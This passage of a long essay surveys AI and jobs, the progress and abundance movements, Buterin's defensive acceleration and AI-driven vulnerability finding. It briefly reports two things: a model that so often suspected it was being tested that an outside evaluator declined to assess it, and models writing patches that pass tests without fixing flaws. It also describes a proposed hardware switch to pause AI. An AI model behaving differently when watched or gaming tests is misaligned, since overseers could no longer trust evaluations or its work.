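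Smith doubts that the price of computing power would fall like that, because a society made rich by AI would keep finding new uses for it and bid the price up without limit. Restrepo's model supports him only in part. Computing power always has some price in the model, so wages never reach zero, but that price eventually settles at a fixed level, and wages stop growing even as the economy continues to grow. Restrepo compares the processing power of all human brains with an estimate of what computers could eventually supply. On those figures, workers would end up with less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income.

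Even that tiny share could be a good living, because total income would be so vast. Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much. Individual workers can still lose badly. The change is gradual when computing power is scarce, because automating a worker's tasks is profitable only one at a time, as more chips become available. When computing power is plentiful, a worker's pay can drop suddenly once AI can do the last of her tasks.

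A zone without AI would also need land and energy. Hendrickson's Adam has somewhere to grow his carrots, but horses had no land of their own when cars arrived. They were still comparatively good at pulling things, but this did not save them because, as Smith explains, the land under their stables and the time people spent looking after them had become more valuable for other purposes. People still keep horses for pleasure, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes, but far fewer of them.

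The owners of data centres could outbid people for energy and land in the same way. Smith therefore says that good jobs for everyone are possible but not guaranteed, and he favours laws to stop AI from using too much of either resource. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Barnett doubts that this expansion can continue forever, because technology must eventually run into physical limits. He guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within a century.

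Barnett adds that people could still live well on dividends or public payments. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Andreessen accepts welfare for the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income, the most obvious remedy if he is wrong about wages, writing that it would turn people into "zoo animals".

### American jobs in late 2026

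In November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT, US unemployment was 4.0%, so anyone who expected AI to have caused mass unemployment by then was mistaken. But the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 5 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate drops from 5% to about 4% without anyone finding a job.

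Similarly, in November the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Over the year, hourly wages rose by 3% and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker's hourly pay bought slightly less. Economists disagreed about how worrying this was. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", since an economy cannot add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one is already employed. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) mentions high interest rates and inflation, which can discourage hiring with or without AI.

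Office work is a better place to look for AI's effects. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that employers are never hiring these workers, rather than laying them off, so the shortfall doesn't show up in layoff figures. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Andreessen would expect this growth in other work, but the totals don't show whether people who wanted office jobs took the new jobs, or what those jobs pay.

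The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since GPT-4 was a month old in April 2023 and few companies can have reorganised around it by then. Job advertisements are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, but the share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

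The investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimates that construction connected with data centres has gained 319,000 jobs since 2022, relative to the wider trend in construction. The two figures are not comparable, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has added 111,000 jobs. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, while the construction estimate measures a departure from a trend and covers jobs that end when the building work is finished.

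The layoff count also depends on the reasons companies choose to give, so a drop in the count does not mean that AI has become less capable. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that the number of job cuts employers blamed on AI fell 97%, from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October.

Low unemployment may also end in a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in October that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs had found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence of how many people AI will eventually displace.

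These figures cannot confirm Andreessen's guarantee, because it covers any level of technology. Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI, and people whose work it takes over can still move to jobs it does badly, as workers did after earlier inventions. The guarantee matters most once AI does every job better and more cheaply than people do, and no country has employment statistics from such an economy.

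## Progress studies and the abundance movement

People in progress studies and the abundance movement are more moderate than Verdon and Andreessen but want growth just as much. Verdon and Andreessen each start from a theory of where progress comes from, while this group thinks the causes of growth still need study. Its members often want governments to work better as well as do less.

In July 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called in *The Atlantic* for a new science of progress. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. *We need a new science of progress* (2019), the extract Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution, complains that research on the subject was scattered and that no broad movement was trying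 to speed progress up. Their proposed field, progress studies, would examine successful people, institutions and policies and recommend ways to get more progress, so they considered it closer to medicine than to biology. Some sociologists and scholars of technology replied that they had studied these forces for years, though the Psychology of Technology Institute's *On Progress* points out that the real novelty was the aim of recommending how to increase progress.

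Jason Crawford, a former software engineer and start-up founder, became one of the movement's main writers. His Roots of Progress Institute runs fellowships and a conference, and in his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* he judges technology by how well it serves human life.

Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* and Derek Thompson of *The Atlantic* brought a related argument to the American left in *Abundance*, published in March 2025. In *An Abundant Blindspot*, Watkins (2025) quotes their thesis, "we need to build and invent more of what we need", and their admission that it sounds too simple, and agrees that it is too simple.

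Most of the book is about why this simple thing doesn't happen. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Abundance*, the authors blame a "procedural kludge" of well-meant goals and rules, and liberals' habit of settling public questions in court. 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted* describes a building project in which one step took over 500 days and produced only a list of the paperwork still to file. Energy will need far more permissions than housing. The Interstate Highway System is 49,000 miles long, while a clean-energy system would touch more than 500,000 miles of land, according to the book's figures as quoted in a reader's Goodreads review. The authors also want public science funding to reach younger researchers with riskier ideas.

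Crawford makes similar complaints about nuclear power and medical treatments, so the two movements agree that rich countries often have the money and engineers to build what they need but have made it too hard to get permission. The remedy is not always a smaller state. Boston Review's *The Real Path to Abundance* quotes Klein and Thompson's view that government can accelerate invention, but objects that they mostly limit its role to funding private companies and clearing obstacles for them.

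### What follows for AI

The argument for building power lines faster relies on the fact that engineers already know how the lines fail and how to repair them, so a fifth year of hearings adds little to that knowledge. Anyone using the same argument against a rule on frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, would have to show that the rule is also very burdensome and does very little to protect people.

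Some AI rules probably fail that test. Crawford (2026) cites the policy writer Dean Ball's complaint about a New York bill that would require estate agents who use AI to carry out an impact assessment every year. Ball thinks such paperwork discourages people from experimenting with a general-purpose tool. But his objection is a poor reason to exempt a handful of developers from checking whether a new model can help someone make a virus.

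Drug trials are a closer comparison, and they support the case for testing. Ruxandra Teslo, a former fellow of Crawford's institute, works on making clinical trials faster, cheaper and more accessible, which is very different from allowing untested drugs to be sold. The equivalent for AI would be good safety tests that take weeks, with enough skilled people to run them.

The movement's diagnosis is relevant to the benefits of AI, because many of them have to pass through the same bottlenecks. If AI cut the time needed to find a promising drug from four years to one, but trials and approval still took eight, patients would wait nine years instead of twelve. Halving the time for trials and approval would save them another four years.

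In a May 2026 *New York Times* column, Klein raised a related worry that the debate about preventing harm had crowded out the question of how AI could benefit the public, according to the AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026). He expects public benefits only if governments invest in data, financing and computing power, whereas Andreessen expects markets to spread most of the gains by themselves.

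### How much risk to accept

Crawford thinks safety is part of progress, and electrical safety is one of his examples. When electricity began to replace candles and oil lamps, insurers were surprised to see more fires. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to faulty wiring and appliances, and they sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) to test such products. UL's staff put one cheap toaster on a pine board, and it was in flames within six minutes. Crawford writes in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* that UL had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance by 1923, and that buyers would pay extra for its label.

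He even denies that there is a trade-off between safety and progress. He admits that drugs would reach the market sooner without trials, but he measures progress in medicine by people's health, and untested drugs are bad for it. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how fast to develop AI. In *Pausing AI is progress*, Elmore and De Simone argue for a pause from nearly the same premise, using the example of the door that fell off a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-air.

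The disagreement is over whether developers can find and fix the dangers while they keep building. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, Crawford fears a regulator that would demand proof of safety and approve nothing, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. He prefers the American approach to self-driving cars, which companies have introduced gradually while testing them. He expects people to stay in charge of AI, moving up into management and eventually governance.

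Crawford still takes misalignment seriously. In February 2026 he discussed research by Anthropic suggesting that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. He replied that as systems become more coherent, they will also become better at pursuing a wrong goal. He had earlier called outside testers the Underwriters' Laboratories of AI, but he now passed on a report that one of them, Apollo Research, had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. The report makes the comparison look optimistic, because a model that suspects it is being tested, unlike a household appliance, may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

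Cowen worries less about particular dangers because he doubts that anyone can foresee them. His fullest statement of this view is *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He argues that nobody in Gutenberg's time predicted what printing would do, so the right response to forecasts of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He supports work on alignment and has funded some of it, but he wants America to "take the plunge".

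But many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. If AI could cause a catastrophe in 100 independent ways, each with a 0.3% probability, the chance of at least one would be about 26%. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who put the existential risk from AI at 33%, called Cowen's reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* added that real uncertainty should make optimists less hopeful as well as pessimists more hopeful.

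*0. Introduction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly agrees with Cowen. If history is as complex and dependent on context as it looks, people may overestimate their ability to forecast. But in that case, the history of printing, which Cowen relies on heavily, is also a poor guide to AI.

Cowen's better argument is that the world will change radically anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option. He expected no international cooperation and did not want to wait for a Chinese version of the alignment problem. But even if a country can't avoid radical change, it can still spend three weeks testing a model before releasing it.

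The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that draws on progress studies, is much more willing to plan. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that AI will not by default neutralise the risks it creates. IFP therefore wants government to speed up defensive research, an idea close to Buterin's. In August 2025 it published 16 proposals, including one by Simon Grimm for collecting the data that AI would need to detect new disease outbreaks. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends a consortium to develop verification technology, a fully verifiable data centre, and ways for intelligence agencies to monitor computing power. Such tools could also make it easier to enforce the international agreements that Cowen dismissed.

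Pethokoukis, who interviewed Andreessen about techno-optimism, also takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously. But in *FP! Week In Review #41*, published in Faster, Please!, he dismissed as absurd a proposed deal between America and China to delay superintelligence until 2040.

### Permits for data centres, tests for models

The movement differs most clearly from e/acc on data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. Brookings sees the protests partly as opposition to AI itself. Yglesias (2026), in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real*, thinks the opponents care about local effects. If he is right, cheaper electricity for the neighbours might win over more opponents than a safety law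 would.

One bill in Congress would protect data-centre permits from lawsuits over environmental review. A House committee delayed its vote on the bill in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026). Another bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this requirement with the White House's voluntary scheme.

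A single law could give data centres quick permit decisions and limit lawsuits against them, while also requiring government testing of every frontier model and making developers fix any serious fault before release. Verdon would like the provisions on data centres but reject those on models, since he wants no AI regulation until people understand the technology. Someone who shares Crawford's view of safety and Klein and Thompson's view of permits could support the whole law.

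Quicker permits and model testing are compatible because they deal with different problems. A permit office can find out how much water a building will use, but it cannot tell from the plans whether a model trained there will help a terrorist. The delays also differ greatly in length. If quicker permits brought a data centre into use a year earlier, and each of its models then waited three weeks for testing, every release could still come 49 weeks sooner. The waits would not accumulate, because developers could work on the next model during the tests.

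Senator Bernie Sanders wants to use data centre construction as leverage for AI regulation. His bill, summarised in Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop work on large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety review, jobs, the environment and community approval. It would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which partly answers the objection that companies would build abroad. A halt would also delay computing that hospitals could use for harmless work. But Sanders has a point about timing. More computing power can bring more capable models sooner, so it would be a mistake to speed up permits this year and wait three years to begin testing.

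A House draft comes closer to that bargain than to the imagined law. The trade magazine ENR reports that the draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years and make the new federal standards voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic support it. The campaign group Public Citizen objects that it would remove state protections before federal ones exist.

The abundance movement's dislike of empty procedure can also support stricter safety rules. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, Brundage complains that current rules require frontier companies to publish a safety policy but not to have a good one. UL, by contrast, tests whether a toaster is a fire hazard instead of relying on a statement from its maker.

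Critics suspect that the movement mainly serves the industry. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* calls the abundance agenda a convenient way for big AI companies to justify their demand for energy. Companies will use it that way, so the movement's supporters have good reason to insist on the testing provisions of any such law.

### What old scares can show

People who want faster AI often recall fears about earlier technologies that now look silly. The Roots of Progress recounts that in 1820s Britain, before any passenger locomotive was in service, one writer thought 20 miles an hour far too fast and hoped Parliament would set a limit of eight or nine. *Artificially incautious* (2026) mentions Victorian fears that the telegraph would isolate people and Socrates's worry that writing would weaken the mind.

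These stories are evidence that people can be confidently wrong about a machine hardly anyone has used, and that a law based on their fears can do lasting damage. A permanent limit of nine miles an hour would have crippled the railways. Early rules should therefore be easy to change.

But the stories can't show that most warnings are false. If 30 out of 100 serious warnings came true, someone who collected only the false ones could find 70 examples. If 60 came true, he could still find 40. To learn how often warnings are right, he would have to list them as people made them and then follow up each one, which neither Crawford nor Cowen does.

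Crawford's history includes a warning that belongs on such a list. In 1923 an article in an American medical journal described the dangers of car exhaust, and Crawford writes that catalytic converters became standard on new cars in 1975. A list of scares also leaves out harms that people feared too little. In 1937, for example, more than 100 Americans died from a medicine that its maker had not tested for safety.

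Successful precautions are harder to classify. In the 1970s, biologists called a voluntary halt to some genetic engineering experiments, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed on safety procedures. The feared epidemic never came, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was imaginary.

Most of these technologies also gave people a chance to learn from accidents. Electrical fires destroyed buildings, and the survivors wrote better standards. Learning this way requires survivors, as does the selection that Verdon trusts, and no historical record could include a technology that killed everyone. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* objects to Andreessen on similar grounds, arguing that techno-optimism was right for most of history but that technology has since become too powerful for it.

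Some people who warn about AI are also building it, unlike the man who feared fast trains. They may be exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, but unfamiliarity with the technology cannot be the only reason for their warnings.

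## Defensive and decentralized acceleration

Vitalik Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it leads to deaths. In 2024, he also put the chance of AI causing something as terrible as human extinction at 8% or 9%. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is his attempt to act on both beliefs. He wants technologies that protect people and spread power to arrive before those that harm people or concentrate power.

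### Direction as well as speed

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to Andreessen's manifesto, starts with the benefits of technology. Its chart of life expectancy since 1900 shows dips during the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the rise over the century is far larger than any of them. Buterin concludes that delaying technology by even a decade can be extremely harmful.

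Unlike Andreessen, he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to produce such gains automatically. He thinks new technology often repairs the damage that older technology did, but only when people set out to make it do so. When he visited China in 2014, the smog was bad enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more. By 2020 the air often seemed as clean as in Western cities. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of research that companies and governments chose to fund.

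Buterin explained this with an internet meme in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A boy stands on a road with a bear behind him. In the accelerationist version, the road leads straight to a bright castle, and the boy only has to run. In Buterin's version, the road forks, with one branch leading to the bright castle and the other to a dark one. The boy still can't stay where he is because of the bear, but he has to be careful which road he takes.

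The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed something similar in a 2002 paper on existential risks, under the name differential technological development. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted dangerous ones to come later and protective ones sooner. The order can matter a great deal even if everyone ends up with the same inventions. For example, if designing a deadly virus becomes easy five years before scientists learn to make vaccines within a month, the world is exposed for those five years, a gap it would avoid if the vaccine technology came first.

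Bostrom's principle calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin's 2023 essay is nearly all about speeding up protective technologies, which is partly why accelerationists liked it. According to 80,000 Hours, the essay may be the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known social media account warning about AI extinction have shared approvingly.

### Defence and freedom

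The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against such attacks. Easier defence saves lives, and Buterin thinks it also helps people stay free. People who can hold off attackers by themselves have less need of a powerful protector, who might turn into a tyrant. Buterin's examples are mostly geographical. Mountains protected Switzerland and the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia. The open Eurasian steppe, which he calls the opposite of a utopia, offered no such shelter.

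Mountains have also sheltered warlords, so easy defence is not enough to make a society free. Buterin's argument works better when he applies it to government policy, where good defences can reduce the need for coercion. If a laboratory can produce a vaccine quickly, the state has less reason to punish people for spreading the disease. If computers are hard to hack, the police have less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers.

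In Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), he tests the idea by removing one element at a time.

Without defence, d/acc becomes a decentralised form of e/acc in which everyone gets powerful tools and nobody asks what they are for. That may prevent one group from taking over. But where attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then never giving up power. This approach also leaves people with no protection against AI itself.

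Without decentralisation, a central authority develops and controls the defences. Buterin's extreme example is a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads audio and video for machines to inspect. The scenario comes from a paper by Bostrom on what it might take to survive very dangerous inventions. Buterin objects that the authority may itself be the source of the danger. For example, governments funded research on making viruses more dangerous, and he thinks such research may have caused the Covid pandemic.

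Without acceleration, people try to stay safe by holding technology back. Buterin accepts that this can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons. But he thinks that it gives up too many benefits and that whoever cheats will eventually get ahead.

The test explains why he wants all three elements. It doesn't settle what to do when they conflict.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four domains, according to what they protect.

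In the physical domain, he thinks missile shields get too much attention compared with ordinary infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the explosions. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia invaded. But Starlink is an awkward choice because a single company runs it and can switch it off.

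His biological examples include clean indoor air. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which buildings filter their air and pocket devices warn people when a virus is present. These measures can work even if they are imperfect. If each patient would otherwise infect 1.5 others, and filters and masks together prevent 40% of infections, each patient infects only 0.9. Starting from 1,000 cases, the tenth round of infection would then produce about 350 new cases instead of almost 58,000, without a lockdown.

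For cyber defence, he emphasises zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that lets people prove a statement without revealing anything else. A website that wants to keep out bots could ask visitors to prove that they hold a valid passport and have not already registered. The website would learn that each visitor is a different citizen without learning who they are. Without zero-knowledge proofs, it would have to collect passport details, which hackers could steal and governments could demand.

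The fourth domain is information, where people often disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin admires Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X. It favours notes that people across the political spectrum rate as helpful, so no official has to decide what is true. For example, a note with fifty supporters from each party can score higher than one with a thousand supporters from a single party.

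Buterin told his interviewer that strong defences in one domain can make up for weak ones in another. That may be true of an ordinary war, in which an enemy has to win on several fronts, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who can choose where to strike and needs to succeed only once. If defences stop 99% of cyberattacks but only half of biological ones, a determined attacker will choose a biological attack, against which strong cyber defences don't help.

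### Paying for protection

Markets tend to provide too little of this kind of protection. Suppose a café owner could spend $2,000 on air filters that would prevent $10,000 worth of illness. Most of the benefit would go to her customers and the people they meet. She would save only $500 through fewer days of sick leave, so it would make sense for her not to buy the filters. The inventor of the pump in Andreessen's argument had the same problem, but it is worse for defence because people don't pay afterwards for an epidemic that was prevented.

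Two days after the essay appeared, the physicist Michael Nielsen pressed Buterin on this in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023). He liked the essay's vision but complained that it never specified how markets should change. He pointed out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much.

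Buterin's answer in 2025 was better funding for public goods, which are things that benefit many people but are hard to charge for. He had helped to develop one method, quadratic funding, in which a central pot tops up small donations. A project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on gets

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pot. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100 and the pot adds nothing. The formula rewards broad support, and no committee has to choose the winners. In practice the pot is limited, so organisers scale the payments down.

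The method has two weaknesses that matter for defence. Projects have to campaign for donors, so obscure software gets little money even if thousands of other programs depend on it. The method also gives people no way to object to a harmful project, and Buterin noted that it would in principle fund both sides of a war. When he persuaded one funding scheme to let people pay to reduce a project's grant, many users hated it. He took this as a sign that decentralised groups find it much harder to discourage bad things than to support good ones. This is a reason for such groups to build defences, but to doubt that they can also slow dangerous technologies, as Bostrom proposed.

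His newer proposal, deep funding, is meant to solve the first problem. Jurors compare two projects at a time and estimate which contributed more to a third. AI models then fill in the thousands of comparisons jurors have no time for, and the organisers give most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers. Buterin prefers small comparisons because people are bad at judging large amounts. In one well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000.

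Some private money has followed. The start-up programme Entrepreneur First created a scheme for defensive companies, with an option to invest $250,000 in each.

### If AI arrives before the defences

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that building good defences might take 50 years, but AGI could be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough, and someone would also have to slow down the bad ones.

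In 2025 he therefore asked what regulation he would support if AI were very risky and superintelligence perhaps five years away. He was wary of rules that depend on current technology, such as the training-cost threshold in California's failed safety bill, SB 1047. He also thought an army was the most likely source of a disaster, and governments usually exempt their armies from safety rules.

His first choice was liability, or letting people harmed by an AI sue those responsible. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and liability would lead them to prefer tools that stay under their control. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He suggests making owners liable, too, for equipment that an AI hijacks. A laboratory that left its DNA-printing machine open to hackers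 would have to pay for some of the damage, so it would have a reason to secure the machine.

Liability gives people an incentive to prevent harm only up to the amount they can lose. Suppose the laboratory has a 1% chance of causing $20 million of damage and could remove the risk by spending $50,000 on security. Without the security, its expected loss is $200,000, so it should spend the money. But if the laboratory is worth only $2 million, it can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is only $20,000 and it is better off taking the risk. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem for accidents of this size, but not for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

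If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Governments could begin by registering AI hardware and verifying its location. He also described a more automatic system:

1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into phones or laptops.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each publish a digital signature. At least one of the three has no military ties.
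3. The secure chip checks for all three signatures and lets the hardware run for another week.
4. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies cannot approve one owner's hardware and refuse another's.

The hardware would stop working if the signatures stopped. Buterin likes that armies could not easily get an exemption and that the system would barely affect anyone until an emergency. He thinks a year of concentrated effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

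The proposal has serious weaknesses. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could shut down every data centre in the world, perhaps over a trade dispute. Giving each body that much power conflicts with Buterin's distrust of central control. He hopes AI will help design vaccines and secure software, but because the rule is all-or-nothing, researchers doing this urgent defensive work would also lose most of their computing power during a pause. Exempting them would solve this problem but encourage armies to ask for an exemption too.

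A pause would also lose its effect over time. If better software reduced the computing power needed for a given task to a third each year, it would cancel out a tenfold cut in hardware in about two years and a hundredfold cut in about four. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, and he calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps". His longer-term hope is that people will gradually merge with AI.

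Buterin is an accelerationist about vaccines, clean air and secure software, but only a conditional one about AI, because he supports building a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI hardware. Someone who opposed slowing AI under any circumstances would have to reject that switch. Buterin would use it if nearly superintelligent AI started to do things that risked catastrophe. This restores the half of Bostrom's principle that his first essay left out, which is to slow dangerous technologies. Unlike people who want a pause now, he would build the switch but hope never to need it.

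### The debate with Verdon

Buterin and Verdon debated in March 2026 on a podcast from the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The central question was whether anyone can steer acceleration at all, according to the summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026).

Buterin and Verdon have a good deal in common. The podcast spent about 18 minutes on open-source software, open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines, compared with eight on whether to slow AI down. Both want capable AI spread widely, and in the pandemic Buterin imagines, a citizen gets advice from an open-source assistant on a personal device. Both would also oppose giving one company or government a monopoly on advanced AI, even if it promised to be careful.

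But Buterin doubts that spreading AI widely would keep power balanced for long. In Ethereum, which he co-founded, people worked to stop any one program from dominating, and one program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%. He takes this as evidence that balance needs constant effort. Balance would be harder to maintain among AI systems that can improve themselves, because a small lead could quickly become a large one. Nielsen shares this doubt because information businesses are often winner-takes-all.

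History mostly supports Buterin's view that people can steer technology. Nielsen lists asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer among the dangerous technologies people have given up, even when they were very profitable. Verdon is right that nobody can predict every breakthrough, but governments could ban the ozone-damaging chemicals once they knew what the chemicals did and had acceptable substitutes.

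AI is harder to steer in this way because it has thousands of uses, many of them valuable, and rival countries each fear falling behind. A country can subsidise air filters or security research without a rival's agreement, so it can pursue the speeding-up half of d/acc alone. The hardware pause, however, needs cooperation from nearly everyone who makes or owns advanced chips.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

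Computer security is the best available test of d/acc, because attackers and defenders both started using capable AI at scale in 2026. Finding a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker could use to break in) helps a defender only if someone writes a patch and users install it.

AI has made finding software flaws much easier. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By mid-November, the public catalogue listed more than 100,000 flaws for 2026 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026), more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice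 as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

The share has stayed roughly constant, so the number of exploited flaws rises with the total: 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Google's security researchers, who use a stricter count, also found an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

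Fixing has not kept up with finding. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the programmers who look after each project and are often volunteers. Anthropic publishes a running count:

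| Open-source flaws, by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms confirmed 94% of what they checked, but they checked only a sixth of the total. Most of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, and maintainers had patched about one in eight.

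VulnCheck's review was harsher. It found that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, although Anthropic had reported thousands (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Between early September and early November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes (VulnCheck, 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*).

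The lower figure understates the repairs. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. He also mentions that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found with Mythos and repaired in their own products. Even by the higher count, more than 4,000 reported flaws remain unpatched.

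Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to assess flaws, report them, and design and deploy patches. Its reports also add to this work, since disproving a false one takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. Another six were real but minor, and nine were awaiting assessment.

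Checking reports first seems to help. Cornelißen's own small project verified each of its 120 findings and gave maintainers evidence they could reproduce, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of the reported problems. The comparison with Glasswing isn't entirely fair, since 120 reports to 15 projects are much easier to handle than 5,000 to several hundred, but that difference also supports the point that fewer, well-checked reports may protect people better.

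AI might eventually do the repairs as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed one route and left another open, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult flaws don't represent all software, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of what AI will be able to repair in a year.

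Patches can also put users at risk until they are installed. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers using AI may find this easier than discovering new flaws, and they attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to the rapid use of high-risk flaws rather than a large number of unknown ones. If a company publishes a patch on Monday, an attacker could have a working method by Tuesday, and a hospital that updates its computers on Friday would be less safe for three days than it was before the patch was published.

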